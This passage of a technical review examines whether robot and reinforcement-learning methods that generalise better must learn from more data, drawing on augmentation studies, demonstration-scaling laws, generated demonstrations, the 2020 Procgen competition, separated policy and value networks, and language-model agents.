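| Continuous dropout | Sets three continuous readings to zero | 1.26 |
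| Gaussian noise | Adds normally distributed noise | 1.25 |
| Uniform noise | Adds evenly distributed noise | 1.02 |
| Semantic dropout | Sets 12 categorical readings to zero | 0.50 |

Semantic dropout halved success, probably because it can delete a wall from the map while the recorded action still steers around it. The scaling result is odd because the printed range for the random factor, 0.0003 to 0.0006, would shrink every continuous reading to almost nothing. The range may be a misprint for values near 1. If it isn't, scaling, the most successful transformation, worked by hiding the direction to the goal in most of the training data.

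Yadgaroff and colleagues tried 38 combinations of up to three transformations, each with six amounts of data, from 50% to 100% of the recordings. That gave 228 models, which they trained with 10 random seeds each. Every training set contained the original data and three altered copies. They took the 19 models that did best in the original environment and tested them in four altered versions of it:

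| Test environment | Change from training | Models that beat the baseline, out of 19 | Average relative success of those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | Building slightly moved and turned, 6 obstacles | 16 | 1.77 |
| 2 (medium) | Building barely moved, 17 obstacles | 5 | 1.20 |
| 3 (medium) | Building moved further, 5 obstacles | 17 | 1.80 |
| 4 (hard) | Building behind the agent's starting point, 5 obstacles | 1 | 1.23 |

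The last column makes augmentation look better than it was because it leaves out every model that failed to beat the baseline. In test 4, only one of the 19 models beat it, so the "average" is that model's result. If augmentation had no effect, a fair number of the 19 would beat the baseline by chance, so one success suggests that augmentation did nothing useful there and perhaps some harm. Yadgaroff and colleagues used their best unaugmented model as the baseline, which is a slightly demanding standard. The figures are ratios, so 1.80 could mean a rise from 10% to 18% or from 50% to 90%. Their standard deviations are between 0.98 and 1.53.

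Augmentation helped when the building moved, but mostly failed when there were more obstacles or the agent needed a new route. Five of the six transformations alter only continuous readings, such as the direction to the goal, so they can imitate a building that has shifted a little. None of them adds an obstacle to the map or generates the actions for a route that nobody demonstrated.

Yadgaroff and colleagues assume this trade-off exists. They trained on between half and all of the recordings but did not plot success against the number of demonstrations. That plot, made with and without augmentation, would show how many human demonstrations altered copies can replace.

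### New places or more repetitions

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) does contain plots of this kind for real robots. The collectors recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which they could carry from place to place without a robot. The tasks included pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

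In the main experiment, the collectors visited 32 places, used a different object in each, and recorded 120 demonstrations per place. The researchers then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these place-object pairs, using between 1/32 and all of the demonstrations. They tested every policy in eight new places with two new objects in each. Human testers awarded points for each stage of the task, rescaled so that a perfect performance scores 1.

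Adding pairs kept improving the score, but adding demonstrations soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, the scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. When the researchers varied only the places and kept the total number of demonstrations fixed, policies trained in more places still did better in new ones.

The shortfall from a perfect score followed a rough power law,

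1 − score = β · X^α

where X is the number of pairs and α is negative. The fit predicts that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to score 0.99. With 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations each, the policy scored 0.933, so reducing the shortfall from about 0.07 to 0.01 would take some 37 times as many pairs and nearly 60,000 demonstrations. Nobody has checked this prediction, and the fit rests on six points.

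Reaching a useful success rate took much less effort. The researchers applied the recipe of 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations to two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, and four people collected all the data in one afternoon. In new places with new objects, the success rate was 87.5% for the towels and 90% for the charger, compared with 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse.

These results are evidence against a simple trade-off between generalisation and the number of demonstrations. For a fixed number of demonstrations, recording them in more places made the policy generalise better. This requires travelling and finding new objects, which is easy with a hand-held gripper but hard with a robot bolted to a table. The study tested only in unfamiliar conditions, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained in one place would do better there than one trained in many.

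The sample efficiency also depended on pre-training the policies' large image encoder on a great many ordinary pictures. On the pouring task, the same network scored 0.90 with this pre-training and 0.03 when trained from scratch.

Later work also found that varied training environments help policies generalise. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) trained a robot to stack cups using simulated demonstrations. With the total fixed at 1,000 demonstrations, success on 100 unseen scenes rose steadily as the number of simulated worlds grew from 10 to 1,000. When the number of worlds stayed fixed and the demonstrations increased, success levelled off, and DAgger-style corrections of failed attempts then raised it further. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of samples constant. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally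 improved with more locations, and the policy trained in 104 locations performed nearly as well as one trained in the test homes.

Training data has to vary in the ways the policy needs to generalise. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) tested two methods of improving a pretrained robot policy with up to 16 scenes containing a single object. Success in new scenes rose by 36.5 and 31 percentage points. With new objects, however, both methods at first did worse than the policy they started from, and only one recovered as scenes were added.

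Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, propose a way to decide which demonstrations to collect on a limited budget. For each factor, such as table height or camera position, they remove the demonstrations that vary it, add them back in stages and train a policy at each stage. They fit a power-law curve to the results to predict how much further demonstrations varying that factor would improve the policy, then concentrate collection on the factor with the steepest curve. They often grouped factors in pairs to save work.

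Zha and colleagues compared this with dividing new demonstrations equally among the factors, over five simulated tasks:

| Extra demonstrations | Equal division | Guided by the curves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48.1% | 54.9% |
| 100 | 55.4% | 66.9% |

Twenty well-chosen demonstrations did about as well as a hundred divided equally. This fivefold saving is only a rough figure, because on one task the equally divided data gave a lower success rate with 100 extra demonstrations (56.6%) than with 20 (62.7%). In real-world tasks, the method raised success by up to 26% over other strategies. It needs fewer demonstrations but requires training and testing many more policies. A less demanding version, which compares the policies' internal representations instead of running the robot, worked almost as well.

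Variety does not help much when the difficulty lies in precision. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated arms to insert a peg, stack thin blocks and roll a ball to a target, and varied how exact the robot had to be. The number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate followed

log N = m / (P − c) + n

where P is the permitted error, m and n are constants and c is the smallest error the whole system can achieve. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. Tightening the clearance from 5 to 4 millimetres then multiplies the demonstrations by a factor comparable to that for tightening it from 10 to 5, and below 2.35 millimetres no number is enough. A camera on the robot's wrist or a better demonstrator lowered c, so new equipment can do what more data cannot.

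Each of their data points comes from one training run, and the formula has three constants fitted to about five levels of precision per task, so its close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The steep rise is still clear. It also shows that a robot can need many demonstrations for reasons other than generalisation, since this one had to handle the same few objects every time.

### Demonstrations made by computer

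If the number of places and objects matters more than the number of human demonstrations, a program may be able to create the variety by altering recorded demonstrations. The usual method takes the idea of moving a transition and applies it to a whole task. Suppose a robot has been recorded grasping a cup, and the cup is now 10 centimetres further left. The program shifts the grasping movement 10 centimetres left, because the hand must move in the same way relative to the cup, and fills in a new path to reach it.

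MimicGen, a 2023 system, splits each demonstration into segments tied to particular objects, adapts them to new object positions, and runs the result in a simulator, keeping only the attempts that succeed. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) reports that MimicGen turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 across 18 tasks, and that policies trained on generated demonstrations did as well as policies trained on an equal number of additional human ones. DexMimicGen, a successor for two-handed robots, generated 21,000 demonstrations from 60.

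The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that this can fail because a grasp that suits one object may not suit another with a different shape. Keeping only successes also fills the data set with situations the robot could already manage, so the hardest ones remain rare. Another method, DemoGen, starts from a single human demonstration and skips the test run, which saves time but removes the check that the edited movement works.

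Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest measurement of how useful an edited demonstration is, in *Novel Demonstration Generation with Gaussian Splatting Enables Robust One-Shot Manipulation*. A person performs each task once. The RoboSplat system builds a three-dimensional model of a real scene from photographs, using many small coloured blobs. A program can then move the objects, change the lighting or camera, or replace the robot, and produce new images to match.

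Averaged over five tasks on a real arm, policies trained on 800 generated demonstrations did about as well as policies trained on 200 collected by people. Generating a demonstration took 0.64 seconds and collecting one took 19.1 seconds, so the generated set took about 9 minutes and the collected set about 64, not counting the work of photographing and reconstructing the scene. With 1,800 generated demonstrations, the success rate reached 94.7%.

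Yang and colleagues then changed the lighting, background, camera, objects and robot. Policies trained on hundreds of real demonstrations with ordinary image augmentation succeeded in 57.2% of attempts on average, compared with 87.8% for policies trained on RoboSplat's generated demonstrations. The generated sets were much larger, so the difference reflects the quantity of data as well as its quality. The camera test shows the effect of relevant variation more clearly. When the cameras moved, a policy trained on 1,800 generated demonstrations with varied object positions succeeded in 9.5% of attempts, while one trained on 3,200 that also varied the camera succeeded in 80.6%. RoboSplat does not model physical forces and cannot handle soft objects, so it does not suit tasks that depend on contact.

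Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, removed the human demonstration altogether. Someone films the workspace and types an instruction. A planning program works out how a simulated arm could carry it out, and the system multiplies the successful plans in the manner of MimicGen. Sato and colleagues used the results to fine-tune two pretrained vision-language-action models, and tested each policy 15 times on a real arm:

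| Task | Model | 100 demonstrations by a human operator | 1,000 generated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | π0.5 | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Put a block in a bowl | SmolVLA | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Put two fruits on a plate | π0.5 | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Put two fruits on a plate | SmolVLA | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

It is safer to read the first three rows as ties, since each differs by only one trial, although Sato and colleagues present them as wins for generated data. The generated data also needed ten times as many demonstrations to reach these results, partly because the generated movements contain needless twists of the wrist. The system takes 36 minutes to produce its first demonstration for the block task and 95 for the fruit task, mostly for planning. It becomes quicker per demonstration than a human operator after 73 and 168 demonstrations respectively. A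 person provides only one film, one calibration and one instruction, however many demonstrations the system makes.

Other systems save effort by recording people instead of robots. In *Hand2Robot* (2026), a robot trained on 20 robot demonstrations per task succeeded in 48.3% of attempts. Adding 100 demonstrations by human hands, which software converts into robot movements, raised this to 80.0%, about the same as the 81.7% from 60 robot demonstrations. Training on the human demonstrations alone gave only 8.3%.

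Estimating the working time saved requires figures from a different study. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports 214 recordings per person-hour for human video and 38 for a remotely controlled robot, which occupied two people. At those rates, the 100 human recordings in *Hand2Robot* would take about half an hour of work, and the 40 robot demonstrations they replaced would take a little over an hour. The tasks and equipment differ, so the saving of about half is only a rough estimate.

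Reported time savings vary a good deal with what each system leaves to the operator. In *RoboDream* (2026), an operator moves the robot with no objects present and a model generates the missing images. Collecting data this way was about 2.2 times as fast as collecting ordinary demonstrations, with a success rate of 32.5% compared with 36.3%. *AutoRSR* (2026) reports that generating 1,000 episodes generally took no more than half the time an operator needed for 150, with almost no human supervision.

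### Which variations help a robot most

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested which variations in simulated demonstrations help a model work on a real robot. They trained a vision-language-action model, OpenVLA-OFT, on simulated demonstrations and ran it on a real two-armed robot without any real training data. The tasks were pressing a bell, placing a cup, striking a block with a hammer, stacking bowls and placing two bottles. Each training set had 100 demonstrations per task, regardless of what it varied, and the study included more than 10,000 real trials.

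The real tests changed the tablecloth, lighting, objects, clutter and object positions. These are the success rates, averaged over the five tasks:

| What varied between simulated demonstrations | Altered simulated scenes | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Clutter on the table | 21.8% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Background | 27.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 32.6% | 20.8% |
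| Table height | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera and clutter | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| Table height, camera and lighting | 44.8% | 30.8% |
| Table height, camera and background | 46.2% | 34.2% |
| All five | 52.8% | 37.8% |

Spatial variation mattered most. Changing only the table height helped the real robot more than changing the background, the lighting or the clutter. Jin and colleagues suggest that this variation teaches the model to connect what the camera shows with where the arm must go. Changes in appearance added to the benefit, and varying everything worked best, but the contribution of appearance is uncertain because the study has no run that varies only table height and camera. When clutter varied along with those two, success was only slightly higher than with table height alone. Varying the background instead of the clutter gave a further six points.

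Every training set was the same size, so the wider competence required no extra demonstrations. The robot hand that needed 33 times as much experience under full randomisation was learning by trial and error, mostly to cope with different physics. Here a program supplied the correct actions for each variation, and the variations changed the scene's appearance and the objects' positions, but not how heavy or slippery the objects were. Both differences probably reduced the amount of data needed to handle variation. The results cover only altered scenes and the real robot, so they would not show any drop in performance in the unaltered simulated scene.

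More variety within each demonstration helped too. For the results in the table, the simulator chose a setting at the start of each demonstration and kept it. Jin and colleagues also tried changing it at every frame, which raised success on the real robot by an average of 5.9 points for camera position, 5.6 for background and 0.8 for lighting. They left table height and clutter fixed during each demonstration, because changing these mid-movement would make the recorded actions wrong.

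More realistic rendering improved transfer to the real robot up to a medium setting, but hardly at all beyond it. Realistic physics helped less. Even with every factor varied, the policy hit the block with the hammer in only 11.5% of attempts on the real robot, so variety did not overcome the task's difficulty.

Jin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a model substantially without any new demonstrations. They started with a version trained on 100 plain demonstrations per task, which succeeded in 5.6% of real attempts, and continued training it by trial and error in the simulator. Its average success rate rose to 33.4% without randomisation, nearly as high as imitation with all five variations, and to 42.8% with randomisation. This training used extra simulated attempts, so the comparison does not hold total experience equal.

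## Methods that raise both without augmentation

A fair way to test whether methods that generalise better also learn more slowly is to give every method the same number of steps and score its learning speed and its performance in new situations separately. A 2020 competition did this for ten teams.

### The 2020 Procgen competition

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest at the NeurIPS conference. The organisers trained the ten finalists' code on the 16 public Procgen games and on four new ones the teams had never seen. Each agent had 8 million steps and two hours on one graphics processor. In the efficiency track it could train on any number of levels, and in the generalisation track on only 200 per game. The organisers tested agents on 1,000 random levels of each game, averaged the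 rescaled scores over the 20 games and kept the best of three runs.

| Team | Base algorithm | Generalisation score (rank) | Efficiency score (rank) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | PPG | 0.6083 (1) | 0.7680 (1) | 0.16 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.5290 (2) | 0.6700 (7) | 0.14 |
| Alpha | not stated | 0.5193 (3) | 0.7071 (4) | 0.19 |
| ttom | PPO | 0.4939 (4) | 0.6386 (9) | 0.14 |
| Gamma | PPG | 0.4898 (5) | 0.7231 (3) | 0.23 |
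| zero | SAC | 0.4699 (6) | 0.6431 (8) | 0.17 |
| Xiaocheng Tang | PPO | 0.4523 (7) | 0.6918 (5) | 0.24 |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.4447 (8) | 0.7342 (2) | 0.29 |
| Paseul | not stated | 0.3963 (9) | 0.5847 (10) | 0.19 |
| three_thirds | Reactor and SAC | 0.3694 (10) | 0.6916 (6) | 0.32 |
| Organisers' baseline | PPO | 0.2002 (11) | 0.3695 (11) | 0.17 |

The winner scored three times as high as the baseline on generalisation and twice as high on efficiency, and all ten teams easily beat the baseline on both.

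If methods that generalise better learned more slowly, teams near the top of one ranking would tend to be near the bottom of the other. The rank correlation measures this. It is 1 when two rankings agree, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. With n = 10 teams and d the difference between a team's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 116) / 990 ≈ 0.30

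The correlation is weakly positive, whereas a trade-off between methods would make it negative. Two unrelated rankings of ten teams would give a correlation at least this far from zero about 40% of the time, and without TRI the correlation is 0.03.

The selection of finalists probably lowered the correlation. The organisers picked the ten best teams from an earlier round with 8 million steps and 200 levels, which required both quick learning and generalisation, so methods that were poor at both had already dropped out. Adding the baseline raises the correlation to 0.47. However, finalists could enter different code in each track, so a team might have tuned one agent for sample efficiency and another for generalisation, which would hide a trade-off within a single agent.

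The last column of the table shows a clearer pattern. Every team scored higher with unlimited levels and, as in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments with different numbers of levels, training on more levels took no extra steps. Joao Schapke and three_thirds had the two largest differences, and both their agents replayed stored experience and favoured certain transitions. Heavy reuse of experience from only 200 levels may have led them to memorise those levels, but this is a guess, since zero's agent also learned from stored experience and lost only 0.17.

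### What the teams reported about augmentation

The winning team used augmentation. TRI tried shifts, flips, rotation, greyscale and blocks of colour, and found random shifts worked most consistently. Gamma shifted its images and added blocks of colour, but found it crucial to leave a good share of the images unaltered, much as SVEA does in Q-learning.

MSRL found no benefit from augmentation, dropout or batch normalisation. The team used ordinary PPO, tuned its settings and network at length, and penalised large weights, a method that also helped the racing drones. It came second for generalisation. (According to the text of the competition report, the top two teams in this track used PPG, but the report's table lists Gamma, the other PPG team, fifth.) The organisers add that for some teams the gain from augmentation was insignificant once they had tuned everything else.

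These are the teams' own accounts of what worked during tuning, not controlled experiments. They suggest that some of the benefit other studies credit to augmentation may be due to poorly tuned baselines.

### Larger networks

The team ttom reported that its biggest single improvement came from widening the network. The standard network has three blocks of convolutional layers with 16, 32 and 32 channels, and ttom used 32, 64 and 64.

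This agrees with the tests by Cobbe and colleagues, in which larger networks improved both generalisation and sample efficiency. They multiplied the number of channels by 1, 2 and 4, and so the number of weights by about 1, 4 and 16, and otherwise changed only the learning rate. Some games benefited more than others.

By contrast, larger encoders did worse with SAC on the DeepMind Control Suite until Kostrikov and colleagues added random shifts. The extra capacity probably helped the Procgen agents because they trained for 200 million steps on varied levels.

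A network with four times as many channels needs roughly 16 times as much arithmetic per image, so it saves steps but uses more computing time. Other aspects of a network's design matter besides size. The team zero reported better results from a network that has a quarter of the standard number of weights and learns to emphasise some channels over others.

### Learning the value function separately

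In agents that learn from images, PPO's policy and value function usually share one network. Sharing helps because the network learns useful features much faster from errors in value predictions than from the policy's sparse and noisy signal. On Procgen, two entirely separate networks learn far worse than a shared one.

Sharing also has drawbacks. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, point out that the two objectives can pull the same weights in different directions, and that both have to train on the same data the same number of times. Their algorithm, PPG, keeps two networks and alternates between two phases:

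1. In the policy phase, PPO trains the policy network while the value network trains separately. This continues for a number of updates, and the program stores the states and the value targets.
2. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network learns to predict the stored value targets through an extra output. A penalty keeps its actions as they were.

The loss in the auxiliary phase is

L = ½ (V_π(s) − V_target)² + β · KL[ π_old(· | s) ‖ π(· | s) ]

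where V_π is the extra output and π_old is the policy just before the phase began. The policy network thus acquires the features needed for predicting value without changing its behaviour much. The value network gets more training in this phase as well.

On the full range of Procgen levels, PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly every game. Experiments on data reuse help explain why. PPO did best with three passes over each batch of experience, but PPG's policy needed only one. Its value function benefited from many more, with gains levelling off at about six passes in the auxiliary phase. PPO's extra passes apparently helped only the value function. By reusing data where it helps, PPG learns more from each environment step.

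PPG was designed for sample efficiency. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that separating the policy and value functions should also improve generalisation. In their example, two levels of the Procgen game Ninja open with the same layout in different colours, and the correct move in both is to go right. PPO finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and reaching the goal earns 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, chosen here for illustration, the opening screens are worth about 7.9 and 6.1.

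When the screen doesn't show how long a level is, a network can predict the correct values for two levels of different lengths only by memorising which background belongs to which level. If the policy shares that network, its decisions may come to depend on the background too, and fail on a new one. Accurate value predictions speed up learning by making the policy's updates less noisy, so in a shared network the same accuracy that helps sample efficiency can harm generalisation. This trade-off comes from the design of the network.

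DAAC trains the policy network to predict advantages instead of values. An advantage only compares actions within a state, so it depends less on how much of the level remains. IDAAC extends DAAC with another network that predicts which of two screens from an episode came first, based on their features. The policy network learns features that make this prediction impossible, which removes information about how far the episode has progressed.

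Raileanu and Fergus trained agents for 25 million steps on 200 easy levels of each game, with ten runs each. These are some of the mean scores over all 16 games, with PPO's set to 100:

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised level replay | 106.7 | 128.3 |
| UCB-DrAC (augmentation) | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

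All five methods beat PPO on both measures, and the three that separate value learning from policy learning also beat augmentation on both. PPG did better on unseen levels even though its designers had aimed only at faster learning. PPG is 12 points ahead of IDAAC on training levels, but IDAAC is 11.5 points ahead on unseen ones. The table in Raileanu and Fergus's paper shows PPG's lead in training, although they write that their agents led on both measures. The best methods therefore improve greatly on PPO in both respects but still differ in which they favour.

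To test their explanation, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels predicted values less accurately and did better on unseen levels. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because adding levels makes values harder to predict and would improve generalisation anyway. An ablation is better evidence. When the separate policy network learned to predict values instead of advantages, it did worse on unseen levels of the four games they tried. They admit they have no firm theory of why advantages work better.

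Using separate policy and value networks increases computing time. PPG has about twice as many weights as PPO, although a single-network version that blocks the value function's influence during the policy phase did almost as well as the two-network version. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PPG with separate networks can run four to six times slower than PPO with a shared one.

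### Exploring more than the training levels require

An agent that only has to master its training levels should explore just enough to find a good route through each, since further exploration wastes steps. An agent that will face new levels may benefit from knowing what to do in places that the best route never visits.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent trained on 40 starting situations, which differed in the positions of the agent, goal and doorways and in the direction the agent faced. It learned by deep Q-learning and chose a random action with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.01. The experiment had five versions, in which this decrease took between 50,000 and 500,000 steps. In every version, the agent trained for 500,000 steps and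 kept all its experience.

With 100 seeds per version, slower decay improved results on two sets of new starting situations. One set changed only the agent's position and direction, so the agent could have reached those situations during training, while the other also changed the doorways, which made its situations unreachable. The wider exploration improved generalisation with almost no change in the agent's return on its training situations, measured without random actions.

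They then sampled every stored state-action pair equally often, which prevents common pairs from dominating. This agent learned slightly more slowly, so they doubled training to a million steps. By then it did better than ordinary replay in new situations but still trailed it in the training ones.

Exploration can help even in situations the agent could never have reached in training. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cross-shaped grid. The goal is in the centre, and each of the four training tasks starts the agent on a different arm with a different background colour. Along the best routes, each colour always appears with the same direction, so the agent may learn to go down whenever the background is blue, and fail when the background is a new colour. If it explores the other arms first, it sees every colour with every direction, and colour no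 longer predicts which way to go. Exploration here has a similar effect to recolouring images, but nobody has to decide in advance that colour is irrelevant.

Explore-Go begins every episode with a random number of purely exploratory steps. PPO then takes over from wherever the agent has ended up. On a cross-shaped grid, Explore-Go learned more slowly than PPO, reached a similar score on the training tasks and did much better with new colours.

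Learning is slower because PPO needs data from its own current policy and so cannot train on the exploratory steps, although these count towards the training total. In Procgen, the exploratory phase lasted up to 200 steps, or 100 on average. If the rest of an episode lasted 300 steps, a quarter of the experience would not train the main agent. Deep Q-learning can train on exploratory steps, which is probably why the four-room agent gained its breadth with so little extra experience.

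With five seeds per game, Explore-Go made no significant difference on unseen levels in 11 of the 16 Procgen games, seemed to help in three and seemed to hurt in two. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent, which earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar screens, did not find different enough starting points. In the competition, ttom added a similar reward and found training marginally faster but the final score about the same.

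### Object tokens in place of pixels

*SegDAC* cites Almuzairee and colleagues for the claim that methods with strong visual generalisation usually sacrifice sample efficiency, and presents its own results as a counterexample. The method divides the image into objects before any learning takes place:

1. The user supplies a short list of words, such as "robot", "cube" and "background". A pretrained detector draws a box around each thing it recognises.
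2. A pretrained segmentation model finds the exact outline of the object in each box.
3. The segmentation model has already turned the image into a grid of features. The program averages the features inside each outline, which gives one list of numbers, called a token, per object.
4. The actor and the critic, both transformers, receive the tokens with the position of each box and the robot's own joint readings. They train with ordinary SAC.

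Each frame typically has between 5 and 25 tokens, and the number varies as objects appear, overlap or go undetected. The pretrained models never change during training, and the method uses no augmentation.

The researchers trained agents for a million steps on eight simulated tasks from ManiSkill3, such as pushing a cube or placing an apple in a bowl, with five seeds per task. They then changed the camera, lighting, colours and textures in up to 12 ways at three levels of difficulty. SegDAC outscored the earlier methods for visual generalisation by 15% on the easy changes, 66% on the medium ones and 88% on the hard ones. On the hard changes, DrQ-v2 lost more than 90% of its score and SADA lost 59%.

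In the unaltered scenes, SegDAC learned about as fast as DrQ-v2 on all eight tasks and outperformed it on three. It also learned faster than the methods designed for generalisation, which did well on some tasks and collapsed on others. SADA had learned about as fast as DrQ on Almuzairee and colleagues' own tasks, so the loss in sample efficiency seems to depend on the task as well as the method.

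SegDAC is still vulnerable to visual changes. When the table changed to a confusing colour, its score fell by 68% on picking up a cube and by 81% on pulling one with a tool. All the tests were short tasks in simulation, and the agent has no memory. Training took about a day on one graphics processor.

### Language-model agents

Language models that act in an environment rarely receive a reward, because they often learn only at the end of a long episode whether they succeeded. *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two losses to reinforcement learning so that the model also learns from the steps in between. One trains the model to predict the next observation from the current one and its own action, and the other trains it to work out which action led from one observation to the next. Both use experience the agent has already collected. The extra losses start with a weight of 0.1 or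 0.2 and fade to zero, because they interfere with the main task if they stay strong.

The experiments trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, on simulated household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and on online shopping (WebShop). They used either GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, or GiGPO, which also assigns credit to individual steps. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, EnvRL needed on average 68.5% as many training steps (range 60.7% to 77.9%) to match the ordinary algorithm's final success rate, though it sometimes lagged slightly early in training. The extra computation took 1.6 seconds per step, compared with 154.6 seconds for acting in the environment.

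They also tested the trained ALFWorld agents in rooms with new layouts and unfamiliar types of object:

| Model and algorithm | Standard test tasks | With EnvRL | New rooms and objects | With EnvRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, GRPO | 72.8% | 77.4% | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| 1.5 billion weights, GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.8% | 75.1% | 78.8% |
| 7 billion weights, GRPO | 77.6% | 80.4% | 66.5% | 70.2% |
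| 7 billion weights, GiGPO | 90.8% | 94.5% | 79.2% | 81.8% |

EnvRL improved every figure in the table, raising both sample efficiency and success in unfamiliar rooms. The gains are small compared with the spread between seeds, which is up to 5 points on the standard tasks, but they are all in the same direction. In three of the four rows, the drop from standard tasks to new rooms grew by about a point even though success rose on both, so this is another case where looking only at the gap would be misleading.

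A second approach saves much more experience. In Gou, Tu and colleagues' (2026) *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, the model attempts a task several times and can see the record of its earlier attempts. A copy of the model then learns to make the same decisions without seeing the record, and this training requires no further attempts. On 749 software-engineering tasks, this raised the success rate from 5.3% to 51.4%, while PPO reached 17.7% with 9.6 times as many attempts. The comparison slightly disadvantages PPO, because it counts every attempt in PPO's training run even if its best score came earlier.

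On 494 software tasks that the model had not practised, the success rate rose from 4.6% to 8.8%. The model therefore learned something general, but this 4-point gain was less than a tenth of the 46 points it gained on the practised tasks. Gou and colleagues do not report PPO's results on the unpractised tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the more efficient method also generalises better.

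### How much pre-training has already paid

Counts of environment steps leave out the data used in pre-training. SegDAC starts with vision models trained on very large collections of images, whereas DrQ-v2 starts with random weights. The two need about the same number of steps, but SegDAC has used far more data in total. Similarly, a language model can learn from a record of its own failures only because it learned to read such records in pre-training.

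The ALFWorld results give some idea of how much this helps. Before any reinforcement learning, the model with 1.5 billion weights succeeded in 4.1% of the household tasks, the one with 7 billion in 14.8% and the much larger GPT-4o in 48.0%. Wang and colleagues also found that the larger Qwen model did best when the extra losses counted for less, which they attribute to its greater prior knowledge. This is weak evidence, since they tried only four settings per model.

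SegDAC's performance depends on dividing the scene into objects as well as on pre-training. When all the pretrained features were averaged into a single token, the agent did worse on seven of the eight tasks. But the division itself comes from pretrained models, and no version was trained without pre-training, so we don't know how many steps pre-training saves.

Whether to count the pretraining data depends on how often the model is reused. SegDAC used the same frozen models for all eight tasks and changed only the list of words, so each new task needs almost no further pretraining. The general drone policy's long training is similarly spread over many tracks.

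Pre-training did not contribute to the Procgen results, because the competition did not allow teams to submit trained networks. The best teams' agents still learned faster and generalised better than the baseline within 8 million steps.
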